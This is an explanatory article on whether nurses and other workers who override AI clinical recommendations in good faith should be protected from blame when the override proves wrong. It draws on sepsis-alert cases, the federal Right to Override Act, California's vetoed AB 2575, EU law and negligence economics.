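# Protecting good-faith overrides of AI recommendations from blame when the override proves mistaken

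## What an override is and how someone can be blamed for one

An override is a person's decision to act against an AI system's recommendation. Nurses override sepsis alerts, judges depart from risk scores when they set bail, radiologists dismiss marks that software has placed on a scan, and engineers overrule automated fault warnings. Most of these systems advise, and a person decides. When that person overrides the system in good faith and turns out to be wrong, an employer, a regulator or a court has to decide whether to blame them. Often nobody has settled this beforehand. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes hospitals that expect nurses to work with untested tools and give them no guidance on who is responsible when a tool errs.

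Suppose a ward uses a clinical decision support system, software that gives health workers predictions or recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The software rates a patient as low risk, but a nurse thinks he looks unwell in a way the chart does not show and calls a doctor. The doctor examines him, orders blood tests and finds nothing, and the patient goes home on schedule. The tool was right, and the nurse's mistake took up half an hour of the doctor's time, put the patient through a blood draw and added a laboratory bill.

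In the reverse case, the tool raises an alarm. The nurse examines the patient, puts the odd readings down to a condition already under treatment, and dismisses the alarm. By morning the patient is in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool was again right and the nurse wrong, but this time the patient was harmed, and the hospital's records contain a time-stamped alarm that the nurse closed.

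### Mistaken overrides and mistaken reliance

Whichever way the tool points, the nurse's decision can end in one of four ways.

| | The recommendation proves right | The recommendation proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The nurse follows it** | Correct reliance | Mistaken reliance: a patient with a low rating deteriorates unwatched, or a false alarm leads to needless treatment |
| **The nurse overrides it** | Mistaken override: the nurse calls a doctor to a stable patient, or dismisses a true alarm | Correct override: the nurse catches an illness the tool missed, or spares a patient needless treatment |

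"Right" and "wrong" here describe how the case turned out. Many tools produce a probability, and some patients with a 3% risk will deteriorate even when the estimate is correct. Sometimes nobody learns whether the override was right. If the nurse escalates and the doctor starts antibiotics, a patient who stays well may have been at low risk all along, or the drugs may have kept them from deteriorating.

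A mistaken override and a mistaken reliance can do the same damage to a patient, but a nurse who mistakenly overrides the software has rejected a better answer that was on the screen. When a nurse mistakenly relies on the software, the software was also wrong, so the hospital that bought it and the company that built it share the error. More deference to the tool reduces mistaken overrides but increases mistaken reliance, and less deference does the reverse, unless people get better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

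The direction of the override also matters. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting a false alarm could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care, while overriding a correct warning delays a cancer diagnosis and exposes the doctor to liability for the delay. Overriding also takes more work, whether or not the AI is right, because the doctor must document and justify forgoing a biopsy.

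Errors towards caution do have downsides, but these are spread thinly over many patients and are seldom traced to any one person. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to evaluate each one, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

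Published figures for one sepsis tool show how lopsided the visible record of overrides can become. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model across 38,455 hospitalisations. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the model before anyone outside the company evaluated it. In the test, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who dismissed 100 of those alerts would have been right in about 88 cases and wrong in about 12, but an incident review would probably examine only some of the 12 mistakes. Epic has since released a second version that it says performs better.

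It is not always obvious whether following an alert or overriding it is more cautious, because the treatment the alert calls for can itself be dangerous. Scientific American also tells the story of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. After a sepsis alert, the charge nurse told Hart to give intravenous fluids to an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and refused, reasoning that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid and that it might end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. On Hart's account the override was correct, though nobody can know how the woman would have fared with the fluids.

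### What the person stands to lose

Blame for a mistaken override can come from several bodies, which apply different tests and need not agree with one another.

The employer is usually the nearest source of blame. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes the case of Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis, but Beebe was sure that the algorithm had failed to account for his leukaemia. By her account, hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override, and a nurse who got it wrong could face discipline. Acting on that understanding, she drew the blood, and the test came back negative. The medical center disputes her account, saying that the protocol is a recommendation and that nurses face no discipline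 for overriding an algorithm unless the act is "blatantly against standards of care".

Performance scores are a less visible form of blame, and they can penalise an override that was right. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents from NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that manages rehabilitation stays. An algorithm projected how long each patient would need to stay. For 2023 the company set its case managers a target of keeping stays within 1% of the projection, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target,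 and for late paperwork. NaviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures and that it did not judge employees on it alone.

A licensing body can end a career that an employer would have let continue. British regulators have begun to receive a few complaints about clinicians' use of AI. According to HSJ (2026), a trade journal for the health service, the General Medical Council received eight about doctors in 2025 and closed six of them at the first stage. It received six more in the first half of 2026. The complaints concern alleged inappropriate use of AI in general, so they are little evidence of how a regulator would treat a doctor who had rejected an AI's advice.

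Civil liability means a claim for damages, usually for negligence. Sánchez notes that a clinician can face a claim for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding available information after rejecting a correct one. Criminal charges are far rarer. Someone can lose their reputation without any formal finding, even after a correct override. Hart's objection came across as defiance at the time, and Beebe felt that managers saw nurses who questioned a new monitoring device as resistant to technology.

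One American case shows how several of these consequences can follow a single override. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, tried to get the sedative Versed from an electronic medicine cabinet. When the cabinet did not dispense it, Vaught used the override function, mistakenly took out the paralysing drug vecuronium, and gave it to a patient, who died. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death* (2026), the hospital then fired Vaught and settled with the patient's family, and the state nursing board revoked Vaught's licence, but only after prosecutors had taken up the case.

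In 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. WHYY's *Tennessee nurse convicted in lethal drug error sentenced to 3 years probation* reports that prosecutors used the override as evidence, arguing that Vaught had circumvented a safeguard, although other nurses said that hospitals use the function routinely. The judge allowed the conviction to be expunged after three years' probation, but this did not restore Vaught's nursing licence.

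Vaught picked up the wrong drug by accident rather than disagreeing with a recommendation, and the cabinet was not an AI system. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat the nurse who dismisses an alarm after examining the patient. It does show that the hospital, the board and the prosecutor each acted separately, and that leniency from one did not bind the others. Anti-retaliation protection, which forbids an employer to punish a worker for a protected act (here, an override), is limited in the same way. It stops the hospital from firing the nurse, but the patient's family can still sue and the licensing board can still investigate.

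The mix of consequences differs in other jobs. American judges are immune from damages suits over their rulings, so a judge who departs from a risk score has more to fear from public criticism than from a lawsuit. Employers could score workers as NaviHealth did in any job where software logs both the recommendation and what the worker did with it.

### Good faith, authority and the standard of care

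A good-faith override is one that a person makes honestly, within their role, and for a reason connected with the task. A nurse who dismisses an alarm after examining the patient meets all three conditions. An override fails the first condition if the nurse records an examination that never took place, the second if the nurse cancels a drug order that only a doctor may cancel, and the third if the nurse dismisses an alarm to finish the shift on time. A person can act in good faith and still use poor judgement, as when an honest nurse examines a patient badly, and much of the disagreement over protection concerns such cases.

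Written reasons matter because motives are hard to see afterwards. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) tells doctors to record their reasoning in the patient's notes when they do not follow an AI recommendation and that decision has significant implications for care.

Workers who have the authority to override an AI can still be blamed for doing so, and some workers lack that authority. In a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by the union National Nurses United, cited by Becker's Hospital Review, 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, about 250 people, 17% said they were permitted to override the algorithm, 31% said they were not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. These figures come from a union and reflect what nurses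 believed the rules to be.

NaviHealth's case managers, by contrast, could ask for a longer stay, but risked their score each time. Californian law now has a similar gap. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac, compares the bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed and vetoed in September 2026. He signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement, but vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding.

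Courts usually judge whether an override was negligent by the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same circumstances. In the case of the nurse who dismissed the alarm, a court would ask whether a careful nurse with the same patient and the same information might have dismissed it too. The dismissal was not necessarily negligent just because the alarm proved true. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law*, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, explains that doctors who keep to the standard can protect themselves from liability, which may discourage them from following AI advice that is correct but unusual. The standard can change as tools become customary. In a 2019 article quoted by HealthExec, Nicholson Price and colleagues predicted that courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they held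 doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

Outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time, works against this test. Suppose two nurses dismiss identical alarms after identical examinations, and one patient recovers while the other dies. The decisions were equally good, but a reviewer who knows the results will tend to find fault with only the decision that preceded the death.

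Automation bias can also affect the decision itself. It is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers in which the second form appeared. Among cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they worked with the AI. The study was small, and its designers had deliberately put many errors in the test set.

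Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. It may help explain the results of a trial, also in Sánchez's review, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test this explanation against others, such as poor prompting.

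People disagree about what should happen to the nurse. Some would protect anyone who overrides in good faith. Others would keep the consequences for mistaken overrides, so that people take care before they reject good advice. A third group would judge how the nurse reached the decision, as hospitals and airlines do under the safety policy called just culture, and a fourth would hold the hospital and the developer responsible for the harm. These groups disagree on four questions of fact: whether people blame a mistaken override more than mistaken reliance on the AI, whether fear of blame changes what operators decide, whether overrides are right often enough to encourage, and whether protection weakens the checking of AI advice.

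## The case for protecting people who override in good faith

American nurses' unions have pressed hardest for protection, with help from a few Democratic legislators. By March 2025 National Nurses United, which represents more than 225,000 registered nurses, had helped organise over 20 demonstrations at hospitals, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. The nurses wanted a say in how hospitals use AI, and protection from discipline if they disregarded automated advice. Two bills include this protection, though neither has become law. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal Right to Override Act in October 2025, and Liz Ortega, a member of California's State Assembly, introduced a state bill, AB 2575, four months later.

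### The argument

Hospitals generally describe these tools as advisers. The hospital where Adam Hart refused to give the fluids told Scientific American that AI supports rather than supersedes the judgement of its care teams, and Kaiser Permanente said that decisions remain with its care teams. The unions and their allies think this is the right rule but argue that hospitals do not follow it, so human oversight is only nominal. They say nurses risk punishment for rejecting a recommendation, but also take the blame for the harm if they follow a wrong one, because the decision was officially theirs.

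In a statement printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 2575* (2026), Ortega argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased, and that the workers then face professional and legal blame when they follow recommendations that fail. *A.B. 2575* (2026), a fact sheet from the union's Californian affiliate, the California Nurses Association, adds that workers may also fear retaliation short of dismissal, such as a lower performance score or a heavier workload. At a Senate hearing reported by MeriTalk, Markey described nurses who could not override software without permission from a supervisor three floors away, and health workers whose employers had sanctioned them for disagreeing with an algorithm.

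The fact sheet also suggests that this arrangement benefits the tool's developer and the hospital, because when the tool contributes to an injury, both can blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. AB 2575 contained a separate rule against one form of that defence, but its anti-retaliation rule covered only what an employer may do to the worker.

The argument for protecting nurses who correctly override AI extends to those whose overrides prove mistaken, because nobody at the bedside can tell the two apart. Campaigners usually talk about the correct overrides. When Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, National Nurses United said in a release carried by Targeted News Service that he had given hospitals a "green light" to discipline nurses who override unsafe AI. Few people would punish a nurse for rejecting unsafe advice, but if the law protected only correct overrides, nurses would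 risk their jobs whenever they disagreed with the AI. Most of the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model were false in testing, yet a nurse who wanted to be certain of never dismissing a real one would have had to act on them all, and would no longer have been checking the tool.

It is much less clear how often hospitals punish anyone for an override. The 2024 survey by National Nurses United found that 29% of nurses in facilities using devices that capture images and sounds from patients could not change the software's assessments, such as pain scores. Advisory Board (2024) reports from the same survey that 40% of nurses in facilities with automated predictions of patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs could not modify those scores. A nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to act against it, and neither figure measures how often employers discipline nurses. Individual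 accounts are inconclusive too. UC Davis disputes what Melissa Beebe said about its rules, and Hart described an argument with a colleague but no formal sanction. Protection could still be worthwhile if fear alone changes what nurses do, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### The Right to Override Act

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997, 2025) would apply to people who need a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. That includes home health aides, doctors who admit patients to hospitals that don't employ them, and people who make coverage decisions for health insurers. NaviHealth's case managers would probably have qualified, and the company would have had trouble defending a target that penalised them for keeping a patient longer than the algorithm projected.

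The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the output of a clinical decision support system. The definition of such systems covers software built on ordinary clinical guidelines as well as models trained on data, so a simple rule-based alert could count as one.

Employers would have to adopt a policy that lets these workers override an output promptly if, in the worker's own judgement at the time, doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. The protection would not depend on how the patient later fared. The worker would also not have to show that a careful colleague might have agreed, which makes the test more generous than the standard of care a court would apply. A nurse who dismissed an alarm to finish the shift on time would still lose the protection for acting in bad faith, because the nurse had not judged that the override was appropriate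 for the patient.

Employers would also have to tell staff which tools they use and train them in when and how to override, and in each tool's limitations and possible biases. Each employer would need a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members of any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least quarterly, and the employer would have to review its findings along with staff feedback on outputs that people often need to override.

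An employer may not dismiss, suspend, demote or discipline a worker for an override that follows these rules. The ban also covers retaliatory investigations, more burdensome schedules, denied promotions or pay rises, poor performance reviews, loss of admitting privileges, and anything else that leaves the worker materially worse off. A separate provision protects people who complain about violations or help to investigate them.

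Markey's bill would also restrict the sharing of "override data", which it defines as any data on whether people followed or departed from a system's outputs, including audit logs. Employers would have to prohibit sharing such data about a named professional or a group whose members could be identified, but they could still study how well the tool performs. The bill does not define sharing, so it is unclear whether a hospital's data team could send a ward manager a list of the nurses who dismiss the most alarms. The bill makes exceptions for explaining a care decision to the patient and for legal proceedings over malpractice, negligence or a breach of the law, so a family's lawyer could still obtain the time-stamped record of the alarm that the nurse closed.

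Under the bill, the federal health department's Office for Civil Rights, which handles complaints about medical privacy, would enforce the duties to adopt policies and train staff. The Labor Department would handle retaliation and could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. Workers could also sue in federal court, even if they had signed an agreement to take disputes to arbitration, and could ask to be reinstated while the case continued. Besides compensation for actual losses, a court could award between $5,000 and $20,000 for each act of retaliation for an override. For retaliation against a whistleblower who reports a violation, the range is $10,000 to $100,000.

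The protection applies only against the employer. An express clause preserves malpractice and negligence claims over an override, and no provision limits what a licensing board can do.

The bill has not moved since its introduction and was still before the Senate's health committee at the end of August 2026, with three sponsors, all Democrats (LegiScan, *Right to Override Act*, 2025). National Nurses United and two other unions endorsed it (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions*, 2025). Markey included it again in an AI agenda released in July 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

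### California's AB 2575 and its forerunner

Californian legislators had tried something similar before. A July 2021 draft of *AB 858* would have let workers in general acute care hospitals override health information technology and clinical guidelines when they judged it best for the patient. But they would first have needed the approval of the patient's doctor, which is roughly the position Beebe said she was already in. The draft would also have protected workers from retaliation for asking to override, or for discussing an override with colleagues and supervisors. The governor vetoed AB 858 on 23 September 2022.

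AB 2575 also reached the governor's desk, in a narrower form than Ortega had first proposed. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) reproduces the enrolled text, which both houses passed on 31 August 2026. The bill would have barred employers from punishing or discriminating against workers giving hands-on care "solely" because they had overridden a clinical decision support system or relied on it. The workers had to be using professional judgement and acting within their scope of practice.

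The Californian rule covered mistaken reliance as well as mistaken overrides, whereas the federal bill covers only overrides. If an employer could punish a nurse for wrongly following a tool but not for wrongly rejecting it, a nurse in doubt would have a personal reason to reject it. The Californian rule avoids that incentive by treating both mistakes alike.

The word "solely" was a compromise. In early April, the bill protected any override that the worker judged appropriate for the patient. After associations of doctors, hospitals and technology companies objected, Ortega agreed in the privacy committee to limit the rule to action based solely on the override or reliance, and to state that workers must still meet the standard of care. Ortega also dropped a declaration that workers should not be penalised for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved. A June draft of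 the California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026) no longer required hospitals to notify staff that they may override a tool.

By September the bill also included a duty to follow the employer's written policies. A hospital could have used that duty to strip nurses of the bill's protection by writing a policy that they must obey every alert. The enrolled version therefore excluded any policy that requires a worker to accept an output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it. The rule Beebe described, under which nurses needed a doctor's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol, would have tested this exclusion. A hospital might have argued that its protocol requires a blood test and contains nothing about deferring to software, while the nurse could have replied that only the software's alert had triggered the test.

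A worker who suffered retaliation could have complained to California's Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws. The commissioner could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued a citation or filed a lawsuit. To decide whether the override was the real reason for a punishment, the commissioner could have considered the employer's evidence of other reasons, such as an alleged breach of the standard of care, without having to rule on whether the breach occurred. The decision would not have settled any malpractice claim or licensing case.

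The enrolled text also declared that, as a matter of state public policy, workers in direct patient care should be free to use their professional judgement. California courts let employees sue when an employer fires them in violation of a public policy set out in a statute, so the declaration might have given a dismissed nurse a second route to compensation.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pressed for, and that the two they lost would have protected health workers.

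### What the bills would do for the nurse

A nurse might examine a patient, put the odd readings down to a known condition and dismiss an alarm that proves true. Under the federal bill, the hospital could not punish the nurse for that decision, however badly the patient fared. A punished nurse could complain to the Labor Department under the rules of proof for aviation whistleblowers. The nurse would have to show only that the override contributed to the punishment. The hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the override.

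Under AB 2575, the hospital could have said that it was punishing the nurse for poor nursing, such as not taking a second blood pressure reading or giving too much weight to the known condition. Outcome bias would make this explanation more convincing whenever a patient ended up in intensive care after a nurse dismissed an alarm. The commissioner might have rejected it as a pretext if, for example, the hospital had overlooked the same lapse when no alarm sounded. Even so, the Californian protection would have been weakest when the patient was harmed most.

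The two bills also part over other versions of the case.

| What the nurse did | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 as enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the patient and dismissed a true alarm | The hospital may not punish the override | The hospital may not punish the override alone, but may act on a breach of the standard of care |
| Dismissed a true alarm without looking at the patient | Probably no protection, since the nurse formed no judgement about the patient | The hospital may punish the failure to examine |
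| Called a doctor to a patient whom the tool had correctly rated low risk | The hospital may not punish the override | The hospital may not punish the override alone |
| Trusted a low rating that proved wrong | No protection | The hospital may not punish the reliance alone |

Both bills still allow lawsuits and licensing cases. The hospital would usually pay the damages, because employers are legally liable for their employees' negligence at work. But no employer can replace a lost licence. A state board revoked RaDonda Vaught's, and a bill that restrains only employers would not have prevented that. These limits weaken the claim that protection would free nurses to use their judgement, but they also partly address the worry that injured patients would have nobody to sue.

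### Protections outside the two bills

A right to override does not by itself protect the person who uses it. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require developers to design those systems so that overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. The design must also help overseers understand the system's limits and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 will require organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article forbids an employer to punish an overseer for a mistaken override. If an engineer overrules a fault warning on an electricity network and the fault turns out to be real, whether the company may dismiss the engineer will depend on national employment law. California's AB 1979 leaves the same gap in health care.

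The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 governs companies that assign work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. Article 10 requires them to employ enough people to oversee the effects of automated decisions on their workers, and to give those people the authority to override the decisions. It also protects the overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment "for exercising their functions". If software suspended a courier's account for fraud and an overseer restored it, the company could not lawfully punish the overseer just for reversing the decision, even if the courier had committed fraud. The article does not require the override to have been correct, but it leaves open whether a careless override counts as exercising the function.

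The directive protects few people, since it covers the platform's overseers but gives couriers no comparable right to reject the app's instructions. EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the rule into national law, so courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

The right to refuse dangerous work is much older, and it shows how the law can protect a decision that proves mistaken. In Whirlpool v. Marshall (1980), two maintenance workers at an Ohio appliance factory had refused to walk on a wire-mesh screen high above the floor, less than two weeks after a colleague fell through it and died. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. The US Supreme Court upheld a regulation that forbids such punishment when a worker refuses in good faith, has no reasonable alternative, has too little time to call in the safety authorities,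 and faces what a reasonable person would take to be a real danger of death or serious injury. The regulation protects the worker even if the danger turns out not to be real. However, the employer may discipline workers if a court later finds that they acted unreasonably.

This test is stricter than the one in the Right to Override Act, which depends on the worker's own judgement and does not require that judgement to be reasonable. It is also narrower, since the American regulation concerns danger to the worker, and a nurse who overrides a tool is usually worried about the patient. European law comes closer to covering the nurse's situation. Under Article 8 of the EU's 1989 directive on health and safety at work, workers who cannot reach a superior may take steps against serious and imminent danger to themselves or to other people. Their employer may not put them at a disadvantage for it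 unless they were careless or negligent.

Both laws carry over better to some overrides than to others. A worker who wrongly refuses to step onto a screen loses the employer some time. Calling a doctor to a stable patient also loses time, as Hart's refusal would have if the fluids had proved safe. But a nurse who dismisses a true alarm leaves another person exposed to the danger. Anyone who wants to protect that nurse needs a further reason, such as the number of false alarms nurses must deal with.

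Union contracts can create rights of their own. In NLRB v. City Disposal Systems (1984), the driver James Brown refused to take out a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty, and the company fired him. The drivers' contract barred the company from requiring them to drive unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that a worker who honestly and reasonably invokes a right in a union contract is engaged in collective activity that federal labour law covers, even if the worker is wrong about the facts. It sent the case back because such an action can still lose its protection for other reasons, such as breaching the contract.

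A clause letting nurses override software could work in the same way. National Nurses United includes the right to override AI decisions, within a nurse's scope of practice, in its list of rights for nurses and patients. The contract at UC Davis gave nurses a weaker right. Beebe, as a union representative, could request a formal discussion with managers before they introduced a new monitoring device, but that is of little use to a nurse who later disagrees with one of the device's alerts. Many American union contracts also require just cause for discipline, so a nurse punished for an override can often challenge the punishment before an arbitrator, even if the contract does not mention AI. The ruling in City Disposal would help only nurses at private hospitals, because the federal law behind it does not cover state employers such as UC Davis.

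## The case for keeping consequences for mistaken overrides

Hospitals, doctors' associations and technology companies led the opposition to AB 2575. They argued that people who make a decision should answer for it, whatever a machine advised. Three reasons support this view, well beyond Californian hospitals: employers must be able to correct poor judgement, injured people need someone to hold responsible, and people who face no consequences for their mistakes have less reason to take care.

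Correction is necessary because people can act in good faith and still lack skill. Suppose a nurse dismisses twice as many true alarms in a year as colleagues with similar patients. Each dismissal was honest and plausibly explained, but together they suggest that the nurse misreads early sepsis. The hospital has a duty to future patients to retrain or supervise the nurse, and to move the nurse to other work if that fails. A law that protects each override separately makes this harder. The Right to Override Act's limits on sharing override data might also make such a nurse harder to find.

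### Deterrence

The argument about taking care comes from the economics of negligence law. In United States v. Carroll Towing (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed that people are negligent if they skip a precaution that is less burdensome than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Scholars such as Richard Posner and Steven Shavell later explained how such a rule encourages care. The person who decides how careful to be has to spend time and effort on the precaution, while somebody else suffers the accident. Making careless people pay for the accidents they cause gives them a reason of their own to take the precaution.

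Some invented figures illustrate this for overrides. Suppose a nurse suspects that an alert is false. Dismissing it after a glance takes almost no time, but because a few such alerts are true, doing so causes an average of $400 of harm to patients per alert. Examining the patient first takes $15 of the nurse's time and reduces the average harm to $100. Following the alert without question takes $30 of the nurse's time and costs patients and the hospital another $200 in needless tests and treatment. The examination passes Hand's test because it costs $15 and prevents $300 of harm.

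A nurse who thought only of personal cost would choose differently under different rules. The table assumes that any penalty equals the harm done.

| What the nurse does | Total cost to everyone | Nurse's cost if there are no penalties | Nurse's cost if only careless overrides bring a penalty | Nurse's cost if every mistaken override brings a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the alert after a glance | $400 | $0 | $400 | $400 |
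| Examines the patient, then dismisses it | $115 | $15 | $15 | $115 |
| Follows the alert | $230 | $30 | $30 | $30 |

Without penalties, the nurse is best off just glancing at the patient. Penalties for carelessness make an examination the nurse's best option. If every mistaken override is penalized, the nurse is best off following the alert, although the combined burden on everyone is then twice that of an examination.

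Deterrence therefore justifies penalties only for careless overrides. People who would keep the consequences can reply to the unions that liability for negligence already spares those who take care. On this view, a nurse who examined the patient properly needs no special protection, and a law that added protection would help only those who skipped the examination.

Unions reply that employers don't have to follow the courts' rule. In most of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid, unless a contract prevents it. A hospital can therefore punish workers for bad results, even though courts punish only carelessness. Former employees say NaviHealth's length-of-stay target worked in much the same way.

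Outcome bias will also lead a hospital to punish some careful nurses, even if it means to punish only careless ones. In the example, following the alert becomes the nurse's cheapest choice if reviewers wrongly blame more than 15% of the careful overrides that end badly. At 15%, the expected penalty of $15 plus the $15 examination equals the $30 cost of following the alert.

Hospitals can answer that they need discipline because lawsuits seldom reach individual nurses. The hospital usually pays the damages and relies on discipline to correct whoever made the error. If a law banned that discipline but left the hospital liable, the hospital would pay for errors it could do little to prevent. It might then withdraw the AI tool or stop letting nurses make the decision.

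The figures leave out conscience, professional pride and the fear of losing a licence, any of which might lead a nurse to examine the patient even without a threat from the employer. The stronger these motives are, the less a hospital loses by giving up the threat.

### Compensation

A patient injured by a mistaken override may face years of medical bills, and in the United States can usually recover damages only by proving that someone was at fault. The tool was not at fault, so the patient may have no one to sue except the nurse and, through the nurse, the hospital. A law declaring that good-faith overrides are not negligent would block both claims, because a hospital is liable for an employee's act only if that act was wrongful. The patient could still sue the hospital for its own failings, such as understaffing or overwhelming nurses with false alarms, but these are often harder to prove.

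This is a strong argument against immunity from lawsuits, though neither the federal bill nor AB 2575 offered that immunity. It is a much weaker argument for discipline by employers. Firing a nurse does not help pay the patient's bills, and because California law keeps most peer review records out of lawsuits, the family may never learn what the hospital concluded. Patients can also be compensated without anyone being blamed. New Zealand's public accident scheme covers treatment injuries without proof of fault, and in return the law bars most lawsuits over them.

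The deterrence and compensation arguments are strongest where a decision harms someone other than the person who made it, as when an engineer overrules a fault warning and the failure injures a member of the public. They are weaker where the employer bears the loss. If a loan officer overrides a credit score and the borrower defaults, the bank loses its own money and has no injured outsider to compensate. American judges already face no threat of damages, so the case for consequences there rests on appeals, elections and public criticism.

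### The coalition's letter

The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) is a letter to state senators dated 18 August, from a coalition of doctors, hospitals, health insurers and life sciences companies. It makes five objections:

- Workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override a tool without review or supervision, which could harm patients.
- Workers would decide subjectively whether to use potentially life-saving information from the software in a patient's care.
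- Employers could no longer deal with errors of judgement. A hospital that responded to a mistaken override with peer review (in which clinicians assess a colleague's work), discipline or any other remedy would expose itself to liability, and some hospitals might have to reconsider using the tools.
- The bill's disclosure rules assumed that every tool was a modern AI model, so hospitals with older software would have to fill in categories that did not apply to it.
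- The fixed costs of compliance would fall hardest on safety-net providers, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

The bill changed three more times after the letter. CalMatters (2026), a non-profit news organisation that tracks Californian legislation, reproduces the successive versions.

| Date in 2026 | What the amendments did |
|---|---|
| 23 April | Limited the protection to punishment based "solely" on an override or reliance, and stated that workers must still meet the standard of care |
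| 13 August | Added duties to follow the employer's policies and the medical staff's bylaws. Let the Labor Commissioner consider an employer's other reasons for a punishment, and gave the commissioner stronger powers of enforcement |
| 20 August | Excluded any policy that requires workers to defer to a tool. Let hospitals meet the disclosure rules with information from the vendor |
| 21 August | Narrowed the definition of a clinical decision support system, and took the disclosure rules away from the state health department |
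| 28 August | Deleted the disclosure rules |

The claim that peer review and discipline would become impossible was already wrong when the California Hospital Association and its partners made it on 18 August. They had made nearly the same claim in a letter of 8 July (California Hospital Association, 2026) about an earlier draft, which contained the standard-of-care clause but no procedure for weighing an employer's reasons. The amendments of 13 August added such a procedure. Under the enrolled text, a hospital could have reviewed how a nurse examined a patient and disciplined the nurse for a poor examination. Doctors would still have had to follow their hospital's medical staff bylaws, which commonly provide for peer review.

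David Simon, a spokesman for the hospital association, told Capitol Weekly that the bill would shield clinicians from remedial action after a harmful override. Ortega replied that nurses "must still follow the standard of care". After the veto, the California Hospital Association's bill tracker entry, *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, still described a ban on adverse action "even when a patient is harmed". This description is accurate for punishment based on the override alone, but it omits the hospital's power to act on poor care.

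The coalition's argument about the risk of litigation was stronger. A hospital that disciplined a nurse after an override might have had to justify itself to the Labor Commissioner. The technology trade group TechNet and two allied organisations acknowledged that the bill preserved the standard of care, but predicted that combining this duty with protection for both overriding AI recommendations and relying on them would cause lawsuits and uncertainty.

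The objection about unrestrained authority became stronger two days after the letter, when the Senate added the exclusion for policies that require deference to a tool. A hospital might have a tool that is more accurate than its staff at one narrow task, such as spotting dangerous drug combinations, and reasonably want a firm rule against bypassing its warnings. Under the enrolled text, the hospital could have disciplined a nurse who broke that rule only if the nurse had also given poor care or breached some other duty.

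Even so, "without review or supervision" was an exaggeration. A hospital could have required nurses to examine the patient within ten minutes of an alert, repeat the blood pressure reading and record their reasons. It could have disciplined a nurse who skipped any of these steps, since none of them requires accepting the software's output.

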